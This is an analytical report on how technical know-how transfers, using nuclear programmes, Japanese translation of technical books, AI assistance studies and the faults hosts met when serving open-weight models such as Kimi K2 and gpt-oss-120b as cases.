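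Civil help may also discourage proliferation. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argued that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes make a country more capable of building weapons, but they also make a secret weapons project easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions. This result conflicts less with Fuhrmann's than it first appears to, because Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements, which a country can sign without ever building a power station.

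Alexander Montgomery doubted that even sensitive assistance helps much, arguing in 2005 that recipients would still struggle without the tacit knowledge that comes from long experience. In his 2013 chapter *Stop Helping Me*, he studied how programmes fare after receiving help, rather than which countries get weapons, and found that assistance can slow a programme down. A government may buy equipment that its engineers aren't ready to use, or wait for deliveries instead of building its own skills.

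The rough comparison below shows how his result and Kroenig's can both come from the same history. The dates are from MacKenzie and Spinardi, except for the date of Pakistan's first weapon, which is from Kroenig. The last column follows Kroenig's classification.

| Country | Programme began | First test or weapon | Years taken | Sensitive assistance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
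| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | No |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Yes |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 | 11 | Yes |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | No |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | No |
| Pakistan | about 1974 | 1990 | 16 | Yes |

The three countries that received help took 12 years on average, and the six that did not took about six. Leaving out the three wartime allies, which began first, narrows the gap to 12 years against about eight. The sample is far too small to show that help slowed anyone down, and it excludes every country that tried and failed. A more likely explanation is that countries with weaker industries take longer and are also more likely to need help, just as people who see a doctor are less healthy on average than those who do not.

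The same problem can make help look more effective than it is. Suppose 20 of 150 countries want nuclear weapons, ten of those 20 receive help, and half succeed both among the ten with help and among the ten without. Five of the ten countries with help get weapons (50%), compared with five of all 140 countries without help (under 4%). Help appears to make success 14 times as likely even though it has no effect, because only countries that want weapons ask for it.

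Kroenig allowed for this by including measures of a country's motives. But these measures are crude, and a government that seeks help has shown more determination than a measure of its security problems can capture. Suppliers also choose whom to help. In other work, Kroenig found that states tend to help countries with which they share an enemy, and a country with a dangerous enemy has a stronger reason to want the bomb. No outside event, such as a fire or a budget cut, determined which countries got nuclear help, so there is no natural experiment like the ones in the steel and productivity studies.

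The results also depend on what counts as assistance. Kroenig's three helped countries do not include Britain, whose scientists had worked inside Los Alamos, or the Soviet Union, which had thousands of pages of stolen documents. This is reasonable for studying what happens when a government decides to help another build weapons, but it counts two countries that received important knowledge from abroad as unhelped. With only nine acquisitions, reclassifying two could change the estimates a good deal. The helped countries generally got plans, equipment and training together, so one can't tell from the statistics which of these mattered.

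Kroenig and Dennis disagree sharply about how much Chinese help mattered to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Kroenig reports that China gave Pakistan a weapon design and enrichment technology in the early 1980s, and that Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. He presents this help as almost essential. Dennis thinks the Chinese gift did very little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its scientists still had to learn for themselves how to build the weapon. Both judgements depend on what Pakistan would have done without China, which nobody can observe.

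### How a recipient can waste help

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, attributes many failures of nuclear programmes to how governments manage their scientists. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he contrasts states whose institutions let professionals do their work with states in which a ruler governs through personal loyalty, rewards and threats. Such a ruler demands quick results and moves people around for political reasons. Scientists learn to promise what he wants to hear and to hide their difficulties. They may compete for his favour instead of sharing what they know, and the best may stop caring about the work or leave.

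Foreign help does not solve these problems, and it can make them worse. An impressive purchase lets officials report progress before anybody can operate the equipment. If the equipment then fails, the staff may be afraid to say so, and the supplier's advice never reaches the people who need it. Iraq, one of Hymans's main cases, bought a lot of foreign equipment. Mackenzie and Spinardi rank it among the most successful buyers, but its staff still needed time to learn to use what they had. Mackenzie and Spinardi attribute the delay mainly to missing skills, while Hymans emphasises a regime that made such skills hard to develop.

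Libya got even less from its suppliers. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan apparently promised it a complete, ready-to-operate system, but Libya gave up its programme without building a weapon. Other governments were pressuring Libya by then, so poor management may not be the whole reason.

Hymans cites China as an unlikely example of good management. Mao's political campaigns disrupted much of Chinese science, but Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programme, protected its scientists from the worst of them. This may help explain why the programme survived the loss of its Soviet advisers. The case also shows that a country's type of government does not determine how well a project is managed, because a capable official can shelter it from the rest of the system.

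Hymans points out that later programmes have taken longer, even though far more information had been published. By his count, successful programmes that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and the few successful ones that began afterwards took about seventeen. Poor management may be one reason, since many later programmes were in states with weak institutions. But these states also tended to have fewer engineers and less industry, and they faced more export controls and international pressure after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Knowing that a programme failed also makes it easier to conclude that it was badly managed.

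Hymans adds to Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity by giving a reason why information might not reach people who are well qualified to use it. A foreign engineer can teach people to recognise a fault, but they will not ask him about it if they could lose their jobs for admitting to it.

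## When can a document or a computer program take the visiting engineer's place?

In several of these cases, a better manual might have replaced some of the engineers' work. Soviet instructors taught Chinese steelworkers statistical methods that were already in textbooks, and some of the physicists building lasers needed only a sentence that nobody had thought to publish. Whether a document could replace a visitor depends partly on why the knowledge hasn't been written down, and economists have suggested that the reason is often cost.

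### Is it worth writing down?

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offered what they called "the skeptical economist's guide to 'tacit knowledge'". They thought that economists used the term too freely, and that it had come to include much that people could write down if they had a reason to. Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, sets out a simplified version of their classification. It relies on the idea of a codebook, which is whatever a reader needs in order to interpret a message, such as a dictionary of technical terms. There are four categories:

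- **Codified:** people have written the knowledge down, and its users share the codebook.
- **Displaced codebook:** a codebook exists, but the members of a close-knit group no longer refer to it.
- **No codebook:** people could put the knowledge into words, but nobody has done so yet.
- **Unarticulable:** nobody can put the knowledge into words.

Someone who studies a workplace by watching it can mistake knowledge from a displaced codebook for tacit knowledge. Nurses on a hospital ward may exchange a few abbreviations and act on them at once because they have memorised a protocol that is in a binder in the next room. A visitor who hears them may conclude that they share a skill that takes years on the ward to acquire.

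Knowledge that people could write down but haven't is close to Collins's relational tacit knowledge. Cowan and colleagues added another reason why it stays unwritten, which is that writing may not pay. Suppose a supplier can send an engineer to each customer at a cost of v, or write a manual once at a cost of C, after which each customer spends r learning from it. With n customers, the manual is cheaper if:

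C + n × r < n × v, or n > C / (v − r)

If a manual costs $400,000 to write, a visit costs $50,000 and learning from the manual costs $10,000 per customer (all invented figures), writing the manual saves money only when the supplier has more than ten customers. A supplier with three customers will send engineers, and their knowledge will look tacit, even though a supplier with a hundred customers would put the same knowledge in a manual.

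The sum also depends on the recipient, because a customer with little related experience will take longer to learn from the manual, which raises r. If r is as high as v, no number of customers makes the manual worthwhile. If skills improve everywhere, as Kemp argues they have since the first gas centrifuges, documents become more useful without anybody rewriting them. A rival can copy a manual more easily than it can hire away an engineer. The sum leaves this out, though it may matter a great deal to the supplier.

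New technology can also change what people can put into a document. Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge was recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to say how. Bartholomaei points out that police helped witnesses who could not describe a face by letting them choose among pictures of noses, mouths and other features until the result resembled the person they had seen.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) criticised this approach on three grounds in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* First, they said it does not separate knowledge about the world from skill (which they call "know-how", using the term more narrowly than this report does). A complete description of how a good welder works is knowledge about welding, but someone who has read it still can't weld. Second, they argued that most useful knowledge is a mix of tacit and codified, and loses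 some of its original character when people codify it. The police picture, for example, resembles the suspect but may not be good enough for a stranger to pick him out of a crowd. Third, they said Cowan and colleagues assumed that codification is always progress. They concluded that stretching the definition of what people can codify has limited practical use for governments or managers.

Another objection is that codebooks themselves need explaining. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* discusses Paul Duguid's point that a message needs a codebook to make its meaning clear. But a codebook is also a set of messages, so its readers would need another codebook, and so on. At some point they must rely on something they learned without a text, such as their first language. Polanyi similarly wrote that formulae, maps and graphs mean nothing without a person who can judge how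 they apply.

This last objection is correct, but it shows only that documents cannot replace everything a reader knows, and nobody hands a technology to a recipient who knows nothing. A manual only has to contain enough for the recipient to start, and practice can supply much of the rest. The objection about skill is more serious, because it implies that recipients with excellent documents will still need time, and perhaps help, before they perform well. How much of either they need depends on the particular technology and recipient, and can't be determined from the classification.

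### German documents after 1945

At the end of the Second World War, the Western Allies tried to collect Germany's industrial knowledge. Douglas O'Reagan's *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019) describes how American, British and French teams searched factories and laboratories for anything useful, in fields from aircraft to toys. They copied patent applications, production records and scientific papers. They also questioned German scientists and engineers, and hired some of them. The American government offered the resulting reports to any company that wanted them.

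According to O'Reagan, the papers often disappointed firms that had no access to the Germans who had done the work. A company could learn from a report what a German competitor had made and roughly how, but that was often not enough to get the process running. He argues that the experience helped persuade businesses and governments that know-how was valuable in its own right and that they could not get it just by collecting documents.

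The programme tested documents on a far larger scale than the laser builders did, but the test was not a very fair one. German companies had written most of these records for their own staff, who already knew the plant. The investigators were outsiders working quickly, and could easily have missed a paper whose importance only an insider would see. Companies also had less reason to spend money on getting a process working from a public report, because they would have had no exclusive right to the information. The disappointing results therefore show that seized records are a poor substitute for the people who wrote them, but they are much weaker evidence about a manual written for strangers.

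### Technical books in Japan

The Japanese government produced documents for the people who would use them. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue that Japan was the only non-Western country to industrialise in the late nineteenth century because it was the only one whose people could read about the new technology in their own language.

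A search of library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages found that 84% of the books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Somebody who read only Arabic would have had 71 to choose from, and Japanese readers were not much better off. Translation was difficult because Japanese had no words for the steam engine or the telegraph. If each translator invented his own, a reader who had understood one book would be unable to follow the next.

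Having to translate a document could slow people down a lot. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who founded Japan's first cotton-spinning mill, received an English book on spinning from his lord but could not read English. A translator in Nagasaki spent a year putting it into Dutch, which Ishikawa could read. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord had hired him as an adviser.

The government had begun working on the problem soon after American warships arrived in 1853. It set up an Institute of Barbarian Books, whose English-Japanese dictionary came out in 1862, and a much larger dictionary with many technical terms followed in 1871. These dictionaries were almost literally codebooks. The translators built new words from Chinese characters that educated Japanese already knew. For example, the word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines "electric" and "message".

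Between 1500 and 1860, translators put eight Western technical books into Japanese, but by 1900 the total was 608. By 1890 there were more technical books in Japanese, including original works, than in any language except English and French. Juhász and colleagues found that 74% of the translators they could identify from the 1870s and early 1880s had worked for the government. A private translator would have paid the full cost of a translation but could not stop others from paraphrasing it. Technical writing can therefore benefit a country even when it isn't profitable for any one writer.

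Manufactured goods made up about a fifth of Japan's exports in 1883 and around 60% by 1896. The timing is consistent with technical books causing this growth, but many other changes in Japan could also explain it. Juhász and colleagues therefore compared industries. If the books caused the growth, it should have been fastest in the industries where the new technology was most useful.

To measure usefulness, they compared the wording of English-language technical manuals for each industry with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They used cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two texts are. In its basic form it is:

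similarity = (m · p) / (|m| × |p|)

Here m and p list how often each word appears in the manual and in the patents, m · p is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |m| and |p| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no words. Textile manuals score high because they discuss the steam engines and spinning machinery that fill the patents, while charcoal manuals score low. The measure ignores which books the Japanese chose to translate, so an industry can't score high just because it was already growing and wanted translations.

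Between 1880 and 1910, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points a year faster. If two industries began with equal exports, that difference in export growth would leave one exporting roughly twenty or thirty times as much as the other after thirty years. Such gaps are easier to believe in industries that exported almost nothing at the start.

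Of the 37 countries and regions compared, those that spoke English, French, German or Italian showed the same pattern as Japan, though more weakly. Elsewhere, industries with high scores grew no faster on average, and in poorer and Asian regions they tended to grow more slowly. Japan looked like the rest of Asia until about 1890, and the relationship between score and growth turned positive there only after the books appeared.

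This is good evidence that something about access to Western technology changed in Japan in the 1880s. The effect of the books is harder to separate from the effect of better-prepared readers. The government had reformed the schools by 1875, so people who had studied in them were starting work at about the time exports took off. The industries that used the most British technology probably also needed these people most. Other poor countries lacked both the books and such schools, so comparing them with Japan does not separate the two effects.

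Japan also hired foreign experts. Hiring peaked by 1875, years before exports rose, which suggests that the experts could not transform industry without books. But they may have taught people who then made good use of the books. Juhász and colleagues call written technical knowledge necessary but not sufficient, and give the example of a master spinner whose hand movements nobody could describe completely. In Japan, at least, documents and foreign teachers seem to have worked together, and a country that hires engineers without translating the manuals may be wasting some of their time.

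### Assistants that learn from experts

Unlike a manual, an AI assistant can answer questions. The writer of a manual also has to know what to put in it, whereas an AI assistant can learn from records of expert work without anybody stating the rules the experts follow. It can therefore, in principle, pass on knowledge that nobody has codified.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied a case of this in *Generative AI at Work*. A software company gave its customer-support staff an assistant that read their typed conversations with customers and suggested replies, which they could ignore. Its developers had trained it on the company's past conversations, with labels that helped it favour the habits of the best performers. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the economists could compare staff who had it with staff who did not yet have it, using data on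 5,172 people.

Staff who used the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less experienced and less skilled staff, while the best staff became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who had never used it. One would expect this pattern if the assistant was passing on the best staff's methods, because they already knew them.

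During the assistant's outages, people who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The effect was larger for those who had used it longer and had followed its suggestions more closely. So they had apparently learned something and were not just copying replies, much as the Chinese steelworkers kept what they had learned after the Soviet experts left. However, people who follow suggestions closely may also be the keenest learners, and the outages were much shorter than the Soviet experts' forty-year absence.

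Customer support suits this method unusually well. The whole job takes place in writing, so the records contain nearly everything the expert did. The company also had many examples and knew which had ended with a satisfied customer. The method would suit an engineer who adjusts a machine by its sound less well, because that work leaves no such record.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Laboratory work is a harder test because learners have to work with their hands. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In summer 2025, both groups spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped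 laboratory, working on tasks representing parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Apart from safety rules and some practice with AI, nobody taught them anything or told them which materials to use.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hurt. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

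Other results suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner.

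The second percentage is more surprising than the first. The researchers had expected this task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, who shows them how to avoid contamination and what healthy cells look like. Yet more than half of the novices learned it from the internet in eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A film can show a movement that nobody has managed to describe, and viewers can rewatch it and then practise. A good film might have shown the Glasgow physicists how much grease to put on their thread, though they could not have learned from it what they were doing wrong when they tried.

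The AI models did worst when the participants had to choose exact materials. They often recommended the wrong ones, and a novice couldn't tell. People with AI put in their first requests sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right things. Those who used the models most did no better on the cell task than those who used them least. By the eighth week, the people with AI thought it was less helpful than they had in the second, while the people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

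An experienced visitor could have noticed the wrong order before anyone placed it. But no group in the trial had a human instructor, so the trial didn't measure how far the models fell short of one. AI models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of what the best systems could do.

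The two studies can be reconciled because their users, tasks and assistants differed. The support staff were employees doing a familiar job, with an assistant trained on good answers to the same kinds of question. The laboratory novices had general-purpose models, an unfamiliar job and too little background to recognise bad advice. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the novices had low absorptive capacity, and it takes more absorptive capacity to use an assistant that confidently gives wrong answers than to use a reliable manual.

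### Why software may be easier

Installing a program, or moving it to a different kind of computer, avoids some of these difficulties. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, can type the commands itself instead of telling a novice what to do. If a step fails, the agent often gets an error message within seconds, whereas a biologist may wait days to find out that the cells are dead. The agent can then restore a saved copy and try again. Software is also easier to correct after delivery, and the developers of open-weight AI models sometimes publish written fixes.

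The models have also had much more material to learn from in software than in chip design. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Academia x Industry* that public repositories contain billions of lines of code, along with bug reports, tests and records of programs running, while companies keep most chip designs confidential. A mistake in a finished chip is also extremely expensive to fix. The paper presents the opinions of engineers and academics rather than an experiment, but these differences are a plausible reason to expect agents to do better with software.

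This advantage is weaker for software that only one organisation uses. Lee and colleagues describe chip engineers who remember why their team made an exception to a timing rule but never recorded the reason, because they applied it themselves. A new colleague might learn the reason from a review or a conversation, but an agent cannot use it unless somebody records it. If the engineer leaves before that happens, a better model will not recover it.

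Bakal (2026) makes the same complaint about software companies in *Knowledge Activation*. An AI agent has been trained on the habits of open-source programmers, but not on how a particular company deploys its systems or which shortcuts it forbids, so senior engineers spend their time correcting the agent's work. Agents therefore give organisations a new reason to write things down, because the number of times each document is used, n in the earlier sum, may rise from a few to thousands.

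Yahoo, where Bakal works, has tried this by writing 87 sets of instructions for its agents. In a survey, 67 of its engineers estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week. These are the engineers' own impressions, and Bakal was evaluating a method he had proposed. The survey suggests they found the instructions useful, but it doesn't measure how much of the senior engineers' knowledge the instructions captured.

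More instructions do not always help. Bakal cites one study in which files describing a project cut agents' running time by 28% and the amount of text they processed by 16%. In another, such files made agents less likely to complete their tasks and raised the cost by more than 20%. He thinks the difference depends on how well people organise the information. He may be right, but both studies were preprints and neither result is secure. The second finding at least supports Johnson and colleagues' view that codification is not always progress.

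None of this directly tests whether an agent can replace the supplier's engineer. An agent that installs a popular program may be drawing on thousands of public accounts of other people installing it, so its success would not show that it could install a supplier's private system. A better test would give the agent software it had never seen and only the supplier's documents, then compare the result with what the same customer achieved with a visiting engineer's help. The customer would also need to check the installed system's output, since a program can run without errors and still give wrong answers.

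## What is missing when model weights are published without the developer's engineers?

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually adds some code and instructions but sends nobody to help. Many recipients are hosts, companies that run open-weight models and charge customers to use them over the internet. Hosts are a convenient test of what a handover leaves out, because they all start from the same file and anyone can put the same questions to each host and to the developer's own service, then compare the answers.

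### From a downloaded file to a working service

The recipient first needs hardware with enough memory to hold the weights, which take up roughly:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion weights, most stored in about four bits each, so it needs a little over 60 gigabytes. It fits on a single H100, a data-centre processor, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models and hosting services. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights and takes up 658 gigabytes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes someone running it on two powerful desktop computers. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026), so it would need about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits per weight.

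The recipient then needs serving software to run the model. Data centres often use vLLM or SGLang, while llama.cpp is popular on personal computers. The recipient also chooses the numerical precision. Storing each weight in fewer bits, known as quantization, saves memory and time but can make the answers worse. The developer can avoid this by training the model for low precision, as Moonshot did with K2 Thinking.

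A language model continues a single stretch of text, so a small program published with the weights, called the chat template, converts a conversation into that form. It inserts markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and lists any tools the model may use, such as a web search. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and inputs in an agreed format. The model learned one arrangement of markers in training and may do badly with another. Even a developer can get the template wrong. A user's post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, reports that the template OpenAI released with gpt-oss differed from OpenAI's own written specification, mostly in how it handled tool calls.

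The sampling settings control how the software picks each token (a word or piece of a word). The model gives every possible next token i a score z(i), and the software draws one at random with probability:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

T is called the temperature. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. A second setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them to make up a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%. A model can do worse at settings its developer did not intend, even though the program runs without crashing.

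Finally, the software has to process the model's output. A parser finds the tool calls in the text and converts them into a form the customer's program can use, and other checks can reject malformed calls. The host also sets the maximum length of the output. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so a low limit may cut it off before it finishes.

### Kimi K2 on vLLM

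Moonshot designed an earlier model, Kimi K2, to be good at using tools, and published a test that hosts could use to check their copies. vLLM's undated post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a contributor ran the test's 4,000 requests on vLLM. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 tool calls, and a faster version of it 1,301, all valid. The contributor's copy produced 248, of which 218 were valid. More than nine in ten requests ended normally, as they would if no tool were needed, so the failure was not obvious.

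To find the cause, he ran the chat template himself and sent the resulting text straight to the model, bypassing vLLM's own handling of the template. Most of the failures disappeared. He eventually traced the problems to three faults:

1. **A missing marker.** The template has a setting that adds markers telling the model that its turn has begun. For security, vLLM passes on only the settings that a template function openly declares, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for undeclared settings. vLLM dropped it without an error message. The text therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model often carried on writing instead of replying.
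2. **An empty message.** vLLM converted empty messages into a list containing an empty piece of text. The template expected plain text, so it pasted the list into the conversation as programming notation.
3. **A strict parser.** K2 expects each tool call to have a label such as "functions.search:2". Some conversations in the test contained shorter labels from other systems, such as "search:2", and the model sometimes imitated them. vLLM's parser could not find the full stop it was looking for and discarded the whole call.

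The contributor did most of the diagnosis, and Moonshot's engineers helped without needing to visit. They explained why the model was producing the wrong labels, and changed the template and its settings file so that the first two faults would not recur. They also told him that their own service renamed all the old labels in a conversation before the model saw them, and that it used a component called the Enforcer. At each step, the Enforcer blocks any token that would lead to a tool the customer has not offered. vLLM had no equivalent, and Moonshot's engineers began working with vLLM's developers to add one.

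The post reports two different results, possibly from separate runs. In the text, valid calls rise from 218 to 971, and 316 calls are invalid, which would make 1,287 attempts. The table of final results lists 1,007 valid calls and 318 invalid ones, or 1,325 attempts. The table in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* also lists 1,007 for vLLM, so that is probably the figure to use. On either count, about three-quarters of the attempted calls were valid (76% in the table).

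The post describes this performance as in line with expectations, which is true of only one of the two things the test measures. It scores how well a copy decides when to use a tool by comparing its choices with a set of answers from the official service:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The official service also made 82.0% of the tool calls that the vLLM copy made (precision), and the copy made 85.2% of the official service's calls (recall), for an F1 of 83.6%. Moonshot's own service averages only 84% when it repeats the test, because sampling is random. The repaired copy was therefore about as good as the original at deciding when to call a tool.

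A quarter of the copy's tool calls were still invalid, while none of Moonshot's were. Some failed because the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available, which the Enforcer prevents. At least part of the difference therefore came from the software around the weights, though a customer comparing the two services might have concluded that the published weights were inferior.

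This case gives clearer evidence than most of the earlier cases of failed copying, because the weights and the test stayed the same while the software changed. But it does not show how much Moonshot's help mattered. The contributor might have fixed the first two faults without help, by changing vLLM or his own copy of the template, and Moonshot's documentation gave the correct form of the labels. The Enforcer would have been harder to discover, because nothing in the published files indicated that the official service had one.

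### Differences between hosts

vLLM's results were typical in Moonshot's table. SGLang and the hosts Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Together all made between 1,240 and 1,330 tool calls, of which 72% or 73% were valid. Such similar results from different companies probably mean that they lack the same thing, and the Enforcer is the obvious candidate. Groq's calls were all valid, but its F1 was 70%, below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable. Nebius made only 644 calls and had an F1 of 51%.

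Moonshot later extended its testing to other kinds of task. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with its K2.6 model, says that many complaints about K2 Thinking's test scores came from people using the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is reasoning. Moonshot also found other differences at many hosts that were harder to explain. It now publishes most of a set of six checks, including a mathematics test with very long answers that exposes faults short tests miss. It also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find problems before customers do. The post concludes that the knowledge needed to run open weights correctly must be open too.

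Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it gains if customers distrust them, but independent tests have found similar problems with other models. In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics competition paper 32 times on each of several hosts' versions of the model. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores of 93.3% for six hosts, 83.3% for Amazon, 80% for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that always used the medium reasoning level, even when customers requested more. Microsoft fixed this, and within days Azure was also scoring 93.3%.

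OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a guide for hosts, warns that getting the models to work properly "might take some time", partly because they use a new conversation format. OpenAI also published a compatibility test, and several hosts did well on it almost immediately, but the scores don't show whether they had private help.

A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) began a broader comparison. It runs each model itself, following the developer's recommendations, and then gives its own copy and each host's the same three tests, covering tool use, hard academic questions and long documents. A host's overall score is the average of its results as a percentage of the reference copy's:

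score = 100 × (a₁/r₁ + a₂/r₂ + a₃/r₃) / 3

Here a is the host's accuracy on a test and r is the reference's. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool use, compared with 37% for the reference. A host with that tool-use score that matched the reference on the other two tests would score 86 overall. With GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, the main problem was limits on answer length, and the worst hosts scored half the reference or less on the hard questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched their reference, so large differences between hosts are not inevitable.

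Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists the setup of each reference copy, including the serving software version, precision and parsers, in only a few lines per model. This suggests that a competent team can get good results from written recommendations, although Artificial Analysis has a lot of practice. The comparison does not establish that the reference copies are as good as they could be, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above the reference.

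By autumn 2026, ten of the 15 hosts of gpt-oss-120b in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* scored at least 97% of the reference. The two lowest were Together at 81% and Google Vertex at 78%. On the mathematics test a year earlier, Google had also been among the lower scorers, but Together had been among the highest. The tests are too different to tell whether either host had got worse, but some hosts still fell short of the reference after a year.

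Hosts can also differ in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured services in the last quarter of 2025 and found that listed prices for the same model tended to be similar, while speed, maximum text length and error handling varied more. Some services returned the wrong error codes or empty error messages, which makes it harder for a customer's program to recover from faults. Li, He and colleagues work for a company that runs the service their data came from, and they did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good.

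### Ignorance or economy?

A host may serve a model badly because it does not know how to serve it well or because doing so costs more. Only the first reason is evidence that something was missing when the weights were published. Artificial Analysis says that hosts give up some accuracy for speed and lower costs, and that they sometimes release software with bugs.

CompactifAI's low score has a commercial explanation, because the company sells heavily compressed models as a cheaper alternative. The missing marker in K2's conversations was plainly a mistake. It saved nobody any money, and its discoverer published the cause. The motive is harder to judge for the lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, which produced about half as many tokens as the reference. Each token takes computing time, so this looks like an attempt to save money, but Azure's old software would also have reduced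 the number of tokens, and Microsoft fixed it as soon as somebody pointed it out. A host's response to learning of a fault is therefore better evidence of its motives than the fault itself.

In the autumn 2026 figures, the cheapest hosts did not do worst, which is some evidence against the idea that hosts were mainly trading accuracy for lower costs. CoreWeave was the cheapest host of gpt-oss-120b, at about 7 cents per task, compared with 21 cents at Google and 35 at Together, and it matched the reference. DeepInfra, the second cheapest, scored 98% but took 86 minutes per task, compared with less than one minute at Cerebras, so it may have been saving money on speed instead. However, price is only a rough guide to what a host spends, and an expensive host can also sacrifice accuracy to save money.

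*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) offers more direct evidence of economising. It reports that hosts' six reduced-precision versions of gpt-oss-120b, some with names such as "Turbo", scored 9 points lower on a mathematics test than 13 reference versions. This result needs confirmation. The paper gives the largest gap between hosts on that test as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another. It also treats 16-bit copies as full precision, although OpenAI released most of the weights in a four-bit format, so it is unclear why an eight-bit copy should lose so much.

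Even the makers of serving software can't always tell what caused a failure. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* sorts failed tool calls by whether the parser, the model or the deployment probably caused them, with another category for failures that somebody has to inspect by hand.

### Who makes open models run?

Moonshot's engineers helped with vLLM, but developers often leave such work to others. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines three years of work on llama.cpp. The programmer Georgi Gerganov started the project in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's LLaMA model on ordinary computers, and by March 2026 it supported 104 families of models. The study covers all 7,681 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that the project had accepted, and identifies the contributors' employers where possible.

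Among the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the company that owned the model had typically contributed none. Overall, owners did 6.7% of this work, the project's core team did 34.4%, and people whose employer was unknown did 30.2%. Hardware companies were more active because they want models to run well on their products. The project had accepted a median of 40 changes for each type of hardware and five for each model family.

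These figures probably understate what developers contribute. Some of the people with unknown employers may have worked for developers. The count also leaves out the questions that developers' engineers answer and the templates they correct on Hugging Face, which was most of what Moonshot did for K2. Developers may also prefer to help with vLLM and SGLang, which larger customers use. Still, the study shows that outsiders can learn to run a great many models without the developers writing the code.

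The lack of payment helps explain why developers' help is so uneven. In Arora's model, a buyer gets help because it can withhold a final payment, which somebody who downloads free weights cannot do. A developer may help anyway to protect its reputation, as Moonshot seems to have done. Otherwise, outsiders do the work for their own reasons, and someone has to pay them. Gerganov's llama.cpp team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, which gave the project more secure support but made it dependent on a company that also distributes models.

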